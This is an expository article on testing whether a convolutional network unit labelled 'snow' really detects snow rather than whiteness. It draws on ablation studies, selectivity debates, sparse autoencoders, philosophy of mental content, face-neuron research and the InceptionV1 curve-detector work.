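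| Picture | Weight for the correct class | Whiteness unit: output | Whiteness unit: loss | Snow unit: output | Snow unit: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ski resort, white snow | 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Ski resort at dusk, blue snow | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 8 | 4 |
| White bathroom | 0.25 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| White kitchen | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A loss on white bathrooms would count against the label "snow". The lack of a loss on white kitchens would show very little, because the whiteness unit responds strongly to them and later layers give that response no weight. Comparing the two kinds of ski resort is safer because both have the same correct class and therefore the same weight, so any difference in the loss comes from the unit's response. This would hold only approximately in VGG-16, where three more layers of weights follow the snow unit's layer.

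Measuring the unit's activation on the blue snow would be simpler, and ablation would add only whether the network uses that activation.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) reports how much accuracy on each class drops when certain units are removed. One unit, in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, was sensitive to trade signs on a white background. Without it, the network did much worse on ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. These are very different objects, but they often carry lettering on a plain panel, so the drops suggest that the unit detects a visual pattern rather than a kind of object.

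A closer parallel to the snow problem is a unit in a scene-trained AlexNet whose top images were waterfalls. Removing it lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 percentage points and also impaired recognition of fountains and hot springs. All three scenes contain water, but they also often contain white spray, foam or steam, so the losses fit either an object label or one based on appearance.

### The dispute over selective units

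When Bau and colleagues ran their experiment, researchers disagreed about whether units with a clear preference matter to a network at all. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, had measured how strongly each unit prefers one class:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 6 on ski resorts and 2 on other scenes has a selectivity of 0.5, and one that is active for only one class has a selectivity of 1.

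Morcos and colleagues then removed units and measured how much overall performance fell. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, more selective units tended to matter less (rank correlation −0.43). Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and they found no relationship in later layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective units also hurt performance no more than removing others. They warned that trying to understand networks through highly selective units might be misleading.

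Zhou and colleagues confirmed the result for overall accuracy, but found large losses in particular classes. Removing one "bed" unit from the scene-trained AlexNet lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. With 365 classes, a loss of 23 points in one class changes the average by just 0.06 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest loss in any class tended to be greater for more selective units.

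Some large losses among 365 classes could be due to chance, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random mixtures of units. The resulting losses were less concentrated in particular classes than those from removing single units.

They also tested whether a unit's Network Dissection scores for visual concepts could predict which class would suffer most when the unit was switched off. On networks not used to fit the prediction, it was right 38.7% of the time. Although it was wrong for most units, this is far better than guessing among 365 classes, so the scores carry some information about how a network uses its units.

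Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, objected that ablation removes a unit from a network that learned to work with it, and so can't show whether the network needed selective units in the first place. Meta AI (2020) asked whether selectivity is "part of the engine or part of the exhaust". Leavitt and Morcos trained new networks with a penalty on selectivity. In one network for CIFAR-10, the penalty cut average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by about 20 with a loss of only 2%. Networks trained with a reward for selectivity did worse.

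This shows that a network can learn to work without selective units, but not that an ordinary network, which has learned to use them, can lose them without harm. The snow unit belongs to an ordinary network, so the ski-resort result still holds.

Later experiments partly explained why the studies disagreed. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) sorted the units of each layer into 16 equal-sized groups by both selectivity and average activation. They removed one group at a time and counted how many places the correct class dropped in the network's ranking of answers. In all four networks they tested, including a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, removing the group that was both most selective and most active did the most damage. Selectivity alone predicted the damage poorly because it did not separate these units from selective ones that were seldom very active.

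The effect of removing a selective unit also depends on its depth in the network. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) followed a ResNet-50 through its training. In the early and middle parts of the network, selective units mattered most during the first few passes through the training data, and by the end, removing them did less harm than removing random units. In the last part, removing selective units did more harm than removing random ones throughout training. The snow unit is in the last convolutional layer of its network, where these results suggest that selective units matter.

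The measurements no longer seem to conflict. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) describes Morcos as measuring overall performance and Zhou as measuring performance on single classes. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) found that, in an audio model, removing neurons specific to certain musical genres affected the recognition of those genres, while removing random neurons had no effect. Researchers still disagree about how much anyone learns about a network by studying its units one by one.

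None of this is direct evidence about the label "snow". Morcos and colleagues noted that they measured selectivity for classes, not features, and snow is a feature that many classes share. Bau and colleagues found that the units that best matched a visual concept tended to be important to many classes, so a good snow detector need not be very selective for any one class.

### Is zero the right replacement?

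Setting a unit to zero removes its information, but it may also give later layers an input unlike any they normally receive. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which studies language models, calls zero an arbitrary value because there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. Researchers can instead set the unit to its average output, or to its output on a different input.

Zero is easier to defend for the snow unit. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, considers setting a unit to zero unprincipled unless zero is its default value, and rectification makes zero the most common output of many units in convolutional networks. Suppose a unit outputs 10 for one picture in 20 and 0 for the rest. Its average is 0.5, which it never outputs, so using the average would add a faint false signal to every picture. This may be why Morcos and colleagues found that averages did more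 damage than zeros in their CIFAR-10 networks.

Switching off the snow unit for a picture of a ski slope, while the units for mountains and trees stay active, may still produce a combination of activations unlike any in training, and some of the lost accuracy could come from that. This is unlikely to explain most of the loss, because removing the 492 least important units must produce far stranger combinations, and doing so lowered accuracy on ski resorts by only 3.7 points.

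A replacement taken from another picture avoids some of this problem and could also help test the label. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of language models, notes that the choice of inputs for the replacement can control for confounds. For the snow unit, a researcher could take a photograph of a ski resort and swap in the unit's activation map from a photograph of white dunes with the same layout. If the network's confidence in "ski resort" stayed the same with the dunes map but fell with a map from green hills, the unit's response to white sand would be affecting later layers in the same way as its response to snow, which would be good evidence against the label.

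### Other units can hide the effect

Suppose two units both respond to ski slopes, each with an output of 6, and the network answers "ski resort" whenever their total is above 5. Removing either one leaves a total of 6, so the answer changes only if both are removed. An experimenter who removed one unit at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

Mueller argues that ablation systematically misses such redundant causes. It also misses backups, which have an effect only once the main cause is gone. *The Hydra Effect* reports that language models partly repair themselves in this way. Mueller adds that the effects of several causes in a network usually add up, in which case each cause has some measurable effect by itself.

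Researchers can deliberately train a network to have redundant units. Zhou and colleagues retrained their scene network while randomly switching off half of the units in its last convolutional layer at each step, so that it could not depend on any one of them. After retraining, removing a single unit from that layer did much less damage to any class than it had before, but removing one from the preceding layer did more.

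Redundancy is mainly a reason to distrust ablations that find no effect. The snow unit was among the four that mattered most, so a hidden effect is less of a concern than one whose size depends on which other units are active. Bau and colleagues ranked each unit with the other 511 in place. Removing the next 16 units after the top four lowered accuracy by a further 10.5 points, but removing those 16 first might have lowered it by more or less.

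Mueller recommends switching units on as well as off, to catch causes that ablation misses. Bau and colleagues did this in a network that generates pictures of churches. When they forced 20 "door" units to a high output, doors appeared on the buildings, especially where there had been a window, but almost never in trees or in the sky. The function of these units is therefore visible in the generated picture. In a scene classifier, the closest equivalent would be to force the snow unit on for a photograph of a ski resort in summer and record which of the 365 scores go up.

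### What drives a unit and what the network does with it

If the scores for ski slopes, igloos and glaciers all rose and the score for bathrooms did not, "snow" would be a fair description of how the network uses the unit, even though the unit might still respond to every whitewashed wall. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) borrows two terms from neuroscience for this distinction. A unit's receptive field there is what it is sensitive to in the picture, and its projective field is its effect on the output, so a label can describe only one of them correctly.

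| What activates the unit | Effect of its output | Is "snow" right about the input? | Is "snow" right about the use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow of any colour | Raises the scores of snowy scenes | Yes | Yes |
| White surfaces | Raises the scores of snowy scenes | No | Yes |
| Snow of any colour | Lowers the score for beaches and little else | Yes | No |
| White surfaces | Raises the scores of snowy scenes and bathrooms | No | No |

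A network could easily contain a unit that responds to white surfaces but raises only the scores of snowy scenes. Later layers can stop a white wall from counting towards "ski resort" by using other units that respond to furniture or ceilings. The network would then classify snowy scenes well even though no single unit detected snow.

Top images, overlap scores and matched photographs are all evidence about the input, as is tracing the weights that lead into the unit. Ablation is evidence about the use. To combine the two, Melander and colleagues estimate a unit's contribution to an answer. One simple version multiplies the unit's activation h by the gradient of the class score y:

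contribution = h × ∂y/∂h

If the snow unit outputs 8 and each extra point of output lowers the score for "beach" by 0.5, the unit's contribution to "beach" is −4. A very active unit can therefore be evidence against an answer. Melander and colleagues looked for groups of units in a ResNet-50 that contribute together, and compared them with groups chosen by activation. When they chose units by contribution, they needed to remove fewer to stop the network from recognising a class.

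*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) found that, in language models, descriptions based on a feature's effects were often more abstract than those based on what activates it. Combining the two gave the best results, which suggests that each is incomplete on its own.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) proposes choosing a unit's example images by how much the unit contributed to a prediction instead of by how active it was. For the snow unit and the answer "ski resort", these images would probably look even snowier than the ordinary top images. They would leave out images of white walls that activated the unit strongly but did not contribute to the answer, which are the images that someone checking the unit's label most needs to see.

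## What if the unit responds to several things, or to nothing we have a word for?

So far, most of the alternatives to "snow" have been single labels, such as "white". But someone who says the snow unit "is really a texture detector" could mean any of three things, and each calls for a different correction to the label.

- **One confound drives the unit.** It responds to white surfaces, for example, whether or not they are snow. The label "snow" is wrong.
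- **The unit is polysemantic.** It responds strongly to apparently unrelated things, such as snow and bicycles. The label "snow" is incomplete.
- **The unit responds to a blend of properties**, such as bright, grainy and low in contrast. Snow often has all three, and so do some plaster walls, but no everyday word names the combination.

### Sampling the whole range of activation

In an invented example, researchers take one unit of each kind, sort a probe set by that unit's activation, and draw 20 pictures at random from each of three activation ranges.

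| Activation | Whiteness unit | Snow-and-bicycle unit | Blend unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | 20 snow | 20 snow | 20 snow |
| 6–9 | 8 snow, 6 rough plaster, 6 paper | 9 snow, 11 bicycles | 12 snow, 8 rough plaster |
| 3–6 | 5 snow, 7 rough plaster, 8 paper | 8 snow, 12 bicycles | 5 snow, 2 rough plaster, 6 paper, 7 grey carpet |

The top row is the same for all three units. In the middle row, the whiteness unit responds to smooth paper as readily as to rough plaster, so grain doesn't seem to matter. The blend unit responds less to paper, which has no grain, and to grey carpet, which isn't bright. The third unit responds to bicycles, which have nothing obvious in common with snow, and this suggests that it is polysemantic.

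A sample of 20 pictures can still miss a second theme. If bicycles appear in a tenth of the pictures in a range, the chance that none of the 20 shows one is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. With 50 pictures, it is about 0.5%.

It can also be unclear whether two themes are separate. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes one unit that responds to people and brackets, and another that responds to doughnuts and carrots. It also notes that "airplane" and "airport" could count as two concepts or as one, "aviation". Similarly, a unit that responds to both snow and sheep might be polysemantic, or it might respond to anything white and soft-looking, and testing it on pictures of black sheep would help to decide between the two.

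Polysemantic units may be more common in the later layers, where the snow unit is. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) compared units in two successive stages of a network. The median polysemanticity score in the later stage was higher than three quarters of the scores in the earlier one. High-scoring units in the earlier stage tended to respond to simple patterns or to textures such as fur and stripes, while those in the later stage typically responded to more complex things, such as parts of objects.

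### Several images or descriptions for one unit

When a unit responds to several things, ordinary feature visualisation may blend them into one confusing image. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) proposes making a separate image for each one, or facet. The method has five steps for a unit in a middle layer.

1. Collect the 1,000 pictures, out of 50,000, that activate the unit most.
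2. Record how each picture activates the unit's layer, and use these numbers to place the pictures on a two-dimensional map, with similar pictures close together.
3. Divide the map into clusters, for example ten.
4. Average the 15 pictures nearest to the centre of each cluster.
5. Run feature visualisation once per cluster, starting from that average instead of random noise.

For the output unit "bell pepper", the method produced separate images of red, yellow and green peppers. For "grocery store", it produced rows of fruit, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front. The network classified some of the fruit images more confidently as "custard apple" or "fig" than as "grocery store". A facet can therefore show something that usually accompanies the labelled concept, as ski lifts accompany snow.

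If the snow unit's facets showed white, blue and orange snow, they would support its label. Facets of snow, plaster and paper would suggest "white", and facets of snow and bicycles would suggest a polysemantic unit. But much of the variety among facets probably comes from the cluster averages used as starting pictures, because Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which searches from different random images usually ended at the same image. A facet might be white only because its starting picture was. Repeating the search from a recoloured average would test this. The method also returns as many facets as the researcher asks for, even if the unit responds to only one thing.

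Other methods give a unit several descriptions. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) takes texts from several points in the upper part of a feature's activation range, groups them by meaning and labels each group. The method is for language models, but *Clustered Compositional Explanations* does something similar for images by finding a separate formula for each part of the activation range.

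Grouping by meaning could give a whiteness unit three labels and make it look polysemantic, because snow, plaster and paper mean different things. The polysemanticity score in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) has a similar weakness, because it splits a unit's example pictures into two clusters and rises the more the clusters differ in meaning. Researchers could reduce the problem by also checking whether the clusters share a colour or texture.

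### Can a sparse autoencoder separate snow from white?

A common explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has units, so concepts have to share them. Because so many units are polysemantic, many researchers now study features instead. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature broadly as a structure in a model's activations that corresponds to a concept people can interpret. The simplest kind is a direction, a particular mixture of a layer's units.

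Suppose a layer has two units, whose outputs are (8, 6) for a picture of snow and (8, 0) for a picture of a bicycle. The first unit can't tell the pictures apart, but the pair can. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that looks for such mixtures. It converts a layer's activations **h** into a longer list of features **z**, then tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

**z** = ReLU( W₁(**h** − **b**) + **c** ),  **ĥ** = W₂**z** + **b**

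ReLU is the rectification step from the first section, and training finds W₁, W₂, **b** and **c**. In the basic version, training minimises

‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ‖**z**‖₁.

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is the sum of the feature values, and penalising it leads the autoencoder to represent each picture with few features. The number λ sets the strength of this penalty.

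This preference can help with snow and bicycles, which seldom occur together, but it causes trouble with snow and white. Suppose a layer represents "white" as the direction (1, 0) and everything else about snow as (0, 1). The table compares two autoencoders that both rebuild the activations perfectly, assuming every feature direction has length 1.

| Picture | Activations | Sum of features: "white" and "snow" | Sum of features: "white" and "white snow" |
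|---|---|---|---|
| White wall | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| White snow | (1, 1) | 1 + 1 = 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

Training favours the autoencoder with the "white snow" feature because its sum is lower. But that feature merges the concept with its confound, and the "white" feature no longer responds to snow, although snow is white. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) lists both problems among the known failures of sparse autoencoders. Concepts that occur together can merge into one feature, and a general feature can develop blind spots that more specialised features cover.

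Klotz and colleagues also tested whether features respond to the concepts they seem to match. They studied versions of CLIP and DINOv2 that are vision transformers, a newer design than convolutional networks. They first matched features to attributes that people had marked in bird photographs. They then used an image generator to change one attribute at a time, for example by making a plain breast spotted, and checked whether the matching features switched on or off as they should.

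As one common type of autoencoder was given more features, its match to the bird attributes mostly improved, but its response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. A second set of edits removed whole objects from more complex scenes. For these, how well an autoencoder's features matched the labels only weakly predicted how well they responded to the edits. Klotz and colleagues conclude that a good match doesn't guarantee the right response, because a feature may match an attribute through a confound or the background.

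Other ways of scoring these features are no more reliable. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset. In every combination, the autoencoder reconstructed the activations well, accounting for at least 89% of the variation. But established measures of interpretability did not agree with one another or with the paper's own new score.

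For the new score, a language model reads captions of small patches from five strongly activating pictures and describes what the feature responds to. It then uses that description to predict the feature's activation on patches from ten other pictures, five strongly activating and five random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The average score for each combination ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. In a small survey, the model's scores for individual pictures correlated with people's at 0.62, but with only 14 pictures the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87. Without matched pictures, the score would barely help distinguish "snow" from "white, grainy surface".

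Autoencoders may also miss rare features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%, although all four accounted for about 71% of the variation. The autoencoders mainly recovered the most common features. If the same happens in vision models, an autoencoder would be more likely to find a feature for white snow than one for orange snow.

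Korznikov and colleagues used activations from real language models to compare trained autoencoders with versions in which some parts were random or had to stay close to random values. The trained versions scored 0.90 for interpretability and the partly random ones 0.87, so a high score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found features the language model uses.

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports interpretable features in several kinds of vision model, and uses some of them to control what an image generator draws. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats each feature as a hypothesis to test by intervening in the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* sets a similar standard, that raising or suppressing a feature should change the behaviour associated with its concept.

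Most of these studies use vision transformers, but *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes an experiment on ResNet-18, a convolutional network. It scores each feature by the share of its top images that belong to the most common class among them. A feature that responds to whiteness would get a perfect score if its top images were all ski slopes. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that top images may also fail to explain features that aren't confined to one part of a picture. A "winter scene" feature might be one of these.

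*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) explains a feature without using its top-activating images. It shows a vision model a blank white image, artificially raises the feature's activation, and has a language model describe the result. The image has no slopes or trees, so the description can't come from them. But a white image is an awkward choice for telling "snow" from "white", because it is already white. Repeating the test on a blank grey image would help show whether the feature adds whiteness or something more specific to snow.

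Sparse autoencoders could therefore help if the snow unit also responds to bicycles. They do not remove the confound between snow and white, so a feature labelled "snow" still has to be tested on the same matched images as a unit.

### Is there a fact about which one the unit detects?

Suppose all the snow in the training photographs was white and grainy, and nothing else was. Training could then never have favoured responding to snow over responding to white, grainy texture. It is unclear what would make the unit a detector of snow rather than of that texture.

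Philosophers have long discussed a similar question about minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes the problem of how mental states can be about things, as a belief that spring is coming is about spring. One simple answer is that a state is about whatever causes it. A frog snaps its tongue at both flies and small dark dots. If both cause the same state in its brain, this answer implies that the state means "fly or dot", so the frog is never mistaken when it snaps at a dot. This is called the disjunction problem, after the "or".

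Fred Dretske first argued that a state gets its meaning during a learning period, when only the right things trigger it, and that if something else triggers it later, that is an error. Jerry Fodor objected that the wrong thing, such as a dot, would have triggered the state during learning too, if it had appeared. Dretske later argued instead that a state means what it has the function of indicating, and that it has this function because learning gave it its role for indicating that thing. But if two things always occurred together during learning, the state indicated both.

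Fodor answers that a state means "fly" if dots trigger it only because flies do, and flies would still trigger it if dots did not. Critics reply that in the frog the dependence seems to run the other way, since flies trigger the state only because they look like small dark dots.

Ruth Millikan looks at how the rest of the frog uses the state. Snapping has helped frogs survive only when it brought in food, so on her view the state means something like "food", and snapping at a dot is an error. Fodor objected that natural selection can't determine which description is right when several always applied to the same things. "Fly", "food" and "small dark thing" all fitted what ancestral frogs ate.

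Karen Neander argues that a visual state means whatever the visual system has the function of responding to. Evolution selected the frog's visual system for responding to small, dark, moving things, so on her view that is what the frog's visual state means. A frog that snaps at a moving dot has seen it correctly but gets no food. Critics say this account leaves out prey, even though snapping is useful because it catches prey. Some philosophers accept both "small, dark, moving thing" and "prey" as meanings of the state.

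We can apply these answers to a network by treating training as the equivalent of learning or evolution. The table's example is a unit that responds only to white texture and that later layers use to recognise snowy scenes.

| Philosopher | What fixes the meaning | Likely label for this unit |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske (later view) | What the unit indicated when training gave it its role | No clear answer, because it indicated both |
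| Fodor | The cause on which the other causes depend | White texture |
| Millikan | What must be present for the later layers to succeed | Snow, or perhaps a snowy scene |
| Neander | What training selected the unit for responding to | White texture |

Philosophers still disagree about whether this problem has been solved. Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* argues that existing accounts can't solve it and proposes a new version of the function-based approach. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a post on the Brains blog, describes three philosophers who thought nobody had properly solved it, though its author thought the theories had made important progress.

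*Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* discusses a proposal by Schulte that is closer to the tests for snow. Schulte argues that a perceptual state can be about an object, and not just the pattern it makes in the eye, only if the state was produced by a constancy mechanism, which keeps a response steady when, for example, the light changes. A unit that stopped responding to snow at dusk would fail this condition. The paper criticises the proposal, partly for dealing with the disjunction problem by adding a condition that the paper calls ad hoc.

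Predicting how the unit will respond to a new picture doesn't require settling this dispute. A trained network gives a definite output for every image, including kinds that never appeared in training. The labels "snow" and "white texture" still lead to different predictions for white sand and orange snow.

To see where the response to those pictures might come from, suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of two inputs, one for white texture and one for some other sign of snow, such as rounded drifts. Each input is 1 when its property is present and 0 otherwise, and in training the two always have the same value. The target output for snow is 1, so any two weights that add up to 1 work equally well in training.

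The two inputs are identical in every training picture, so gradient descent always changes their weights by the same amount. If the weights start at 0.3 for white texture and 0.1 for drifts, training ends at 0.6 and 0.4, and the unit gives 0.6 for flat white sand and 0.4 for orange drifts. Swapping the starting weights would swap these two outputs but leave the unit's response to every training picture unchanged.

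There is a fact about what the trained unit responds to, but it may depend partly on the random starting values. In real networks, the training method and the difficulty of computing each property also matter. The unit in this example responds to both snow and white texture, so neither label describes it fully.

### Face neurons and pictures that aren't faces

Neuroscientists have asked a similar question about face neurons, cells in a monkey's visual cortex that respond more strongly to faces than to other objects. In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) tested whether these cells respond to faces as such or to visual properties that faces usually have.

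An algorithm called XDream made the pictures by starting from noise and repeatedly changing them, keeping those that made a cell fire fastest. Its image generator isn't limited to realistic objects. A cell counted as a face neuron if its selectivity index was above 0.5, which generally means it responded more than three times as strongly to faces as to other objects. The main analysis used 39 pictures evolved for face neurons and 47 evolved for cells that did not prefer faces.

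The pictures evolved for face neurons activated those cells about as strongly as photographs of faces did. One cell fired 26 times a second above its background rate for human faces, and 64 times a second for its evolved pictures. Bardon and colleagues then showed the pictures to people in six experiments. The table gives the results of two.

| Pictures | People who said there was a face | Average "faceness" from 1 to 5 |
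|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 |
| Faces redrawn by the image generator | 84% | 3.1 |
| Evolved for face neurons | 19% | 1.6 |
| Evolved for other neurons | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photographs of other objects | 5% | 1.2 |

When people described the pictures evolved for face neurons in a single word, they chose "monkey" 14% of the time and "face" only 4% of the time. The image generator's unrealistic style can't explain the low scores, because people recognised most of the faces it redrew.

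Across 131 ordinary photographs, face neurons' firing rates correlated with how face-like people found the pictures, at 0.44 on average. The relationship did not hold for the evolved pictures, which caused high firing rates but which people rated as less face-like. Bardon and colleagues conclude that the cells respond to visual features that are correlated with faces but also occur without them.

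Bardon and colleagues mention some limits. The cells were from monkeys but the judgements were from people, and monkeys might see the evolved pictures differently. Groups of cells might also represent faces even if single cells do not. The standard for a true face neuron is strict, since it should respond only to faces. A cell could fail this standard with artificial pictures and still be a reliable guide to faces in ordinary life. Bardon and colleagues accept that the cells may serve to detect faces, but say that testing this would require interfering with the cells, as ablation does with units.

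Setting and colour can affect face neurons too. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* reports that these cells also respond to the part of a picture where a body suggests a face should be, even if something else is there. A snow unit might similarly respond to bare ground below a ski lift. *Color Tuning of Face-Selective Neurons in Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex* (Duyck, Chang and colleagues, 2021) reports that many face neurons preferred warm colours, but responded only weakly to photographs that kept the colours of faces and removed the differences in lightness. A cell can therefore prefer certain colours without responding strongly to colour alone.

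Researchers could repeat Bardon and colleagues' experiment, this time asking people to describe the snow unit's synthetic images. Snow would be harder to judge than faces, because a patch of white grain could pass for snow, sand or plaster. People would need to see the images next to close-up photographs of all three.

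## What does a well-supported label look like?

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, describes the curve detectors as probably the best-characterised units in that network. Cammarata and colleagues spent months studying ten of them for *Curve Detectors*, and looked most closely at unit 379 in layer 3b. Many of the photographs that activate this unit most strongly show clocks, so it has much the same problem as the snow unit.

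Cammarata and colleagues divide the statement "these units detect curves" into four claims.

- Causality: the units respond to curves and not to something that occurs with them, such as clocks.
- Generality: they respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures.
- Purity: they have no unrelated second function.
- Family: together, the ten units cover every orientation.

### From clocks to curves

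An algorithm that generated images to activate the curve units always produced curves, even when the researchers set it to favour varied images. This counts against the label "clock" and against the units having a second preference as strong as the one for curves.

A unit might still respond to curves only at the top of its activation range and to something else in the middle. To check, Nick Cammarata drew more than 800 images evenly from across unit 379's range and, without seeing their activations, sorted them by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and images with no curve. The groups separated clearly by activation. Some images without an obvious curve also activated the unit, and a visualisation of the earlier units' contributions showed faint curves in many of them. That visualisation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the earlier units include simpler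 curve detectors and may make almost anything look curved.

Strong responses are rare, and most pictures with curves seem to activate the unit weakly or not at all. Cammarata and colleagues attribute this partly to labelling errors. They therefore also weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs, to estimate how much of the unit's total output comes from each kind of picture. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of that output.

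The same calculation could give a surprising result for snow. Suppose a unit averages 10 on photographs with snow and 1 on all others, and 2% of photographs show snow. Snow then accounts for

(0.02 × 10) / (0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 1) ≈ 17%

of the unit's output. Later layers would receive most of their input from this unit when there was no snow, although it responds ten times as strongly to snow.

Photographs rarely let a researcher change one property at a time, so Cammarata and colleagues also drew curves. Some of these drawings activated a unit up to 24 standard deviations more than the average photograph did. The response depended on orientation and curvature but hardly on colour, which rules out colour as the cause. They then drew angles to test whether the units responded to any shape with the right orientation. An angle activated a unit somewhat when one of its sides lined up with the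 unit's preferred curve, and the effect grew as the researchers rounded the corner. The units are not perfectly reliable, though, because tiny changes to a drawn curve sometimes changed the response by several standard deviations.

When the researchers rotated photographs, one unit's response faded as the response of the unit for the next orientation grew. This suggests that the ten units detect the same thing at different angles, rather than ten different things that all happen to be curved. The ten units leave some gaps between orientations, and Gorton later used sparse autoencoders to find mixtures of units that fill several of them.

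Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, add three arguments based on the network's weights.

- **How the network builds the unit.** A curve unit has positive weights from simpler curve detectors, laid out along the curve it prefers, and negative weights from those that prefer the opposite orientation. The researchers found no sign of a second cause in the weights, though they could not explain many of the smaller ones. This is evidence about pictures that nobody has tested.
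- **How the network uses it.** Later units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature take its output as input. This counts against the possibility that the response is a by-product with no further role.
- **Whether a hand-built copy works.** If the researchers' explanation left out something essential, a unit built from that explanation should behave differently. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, set the weights of a small network by hand, and its units responded to drawn curves in roughly the same way as the originals.

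Olah and colleagues accept that the curve units may still respond to some other, rare kind of picture.

None of these tests would have been enough alone. For example, a unit in the next layer, 4a:406, responds to drawn curves facing upwards and, less clearly, to two other angles. In photographs, it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from the side, and Cammarata and colleagues think "tilted circle" is a better description.

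### Snow has no angle to vary

A curve is still a curve after a researcher changes its colour, brightness and texture. Snow would no longer look like snow after all three changes, so we cannot reasonably expect a snow unit to keep responding. It should still respond across the variety found in real snow, such as snow that looks blue in shade or has a hard crust.

| Test of the curve units | Closest test for snow | Main difficulty |
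|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | The same | White grain fits both "snow" and "white and grainy" |
| Photographs from the whole activation range | The same | Few photographs show snow without white, or the reverse |
| Drawn curves | Real snow and salt under controlled light | No simple formula covers everything that looks like snow |
| Rotation | Gradual changes in the colour of the light | The camera may adjust the colours automatically |
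| Weights from earlier units | The same | The earlier units have no reliable labels |
| Use by later units | Removing or replacing the unit's output | The next layer mixes all 512 units |
| Hand-built copy | A simple rule for white, grainy areas | It may match the unit only on the pictures tested |

Drawn test images work best for studying shape. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* describes tests that use shapes from experiments on real neurons, but nobody has a comparable set of test images for snow.

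A curve unit's response should fall as the curve rotates away from the unit's preferred angle. The nearest equivalent test for a snow unit is to turn the light on the snow orange in small steps, but in this test a steady fall in the response is evidence against the label.

Synthetic images may also be less reliable for snow than for curves. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* describes a unit that responds to random noise, such as television static. Optimising an image to activate that unit as strongly as possible might produce a plain grey square. If the snow unit responds to grain, its synthetic image could also show no grain.

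The hand-built copy might be the most useful test to adapt. A researcher could write a short program that marks white, grainy areas, scale its output to the snow unit's usual range and feed it to the later layers in place of the unit's own. If the network still recognised ski resorts as well as before, including those in orange light, it would need nothing more specific than white grain from this unit. If accuracy fell, the unit would probably be supplying something the program missed, though not necessarily snow.

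### Tracing the snow unit's weights

A unit adds up weighted inputs from the previous layer, so a researcher can calculate how much each earlier unit contributed to its response to a given photograph. The invented example below has only three earlier units.

| Contribution from | White snow | Blue snow at dusk | White bathroom wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pale surfaces | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Fine grain | 3 | 3 | 1 |
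| Corners of rooms | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Bias | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Output | 7 | 2 | 0 |

The contributions show that the unit doesn't respond to white bathroom walls only because the corners of the room inhibit it. A test on those walls alone would wrongly suggest that it doesn't respond to white paint. The contributions also imply that the same wall outdoors would produce an output of 5, more than twice that of real snow at dusk. A researcher could check this by photographing an outdoor wall.

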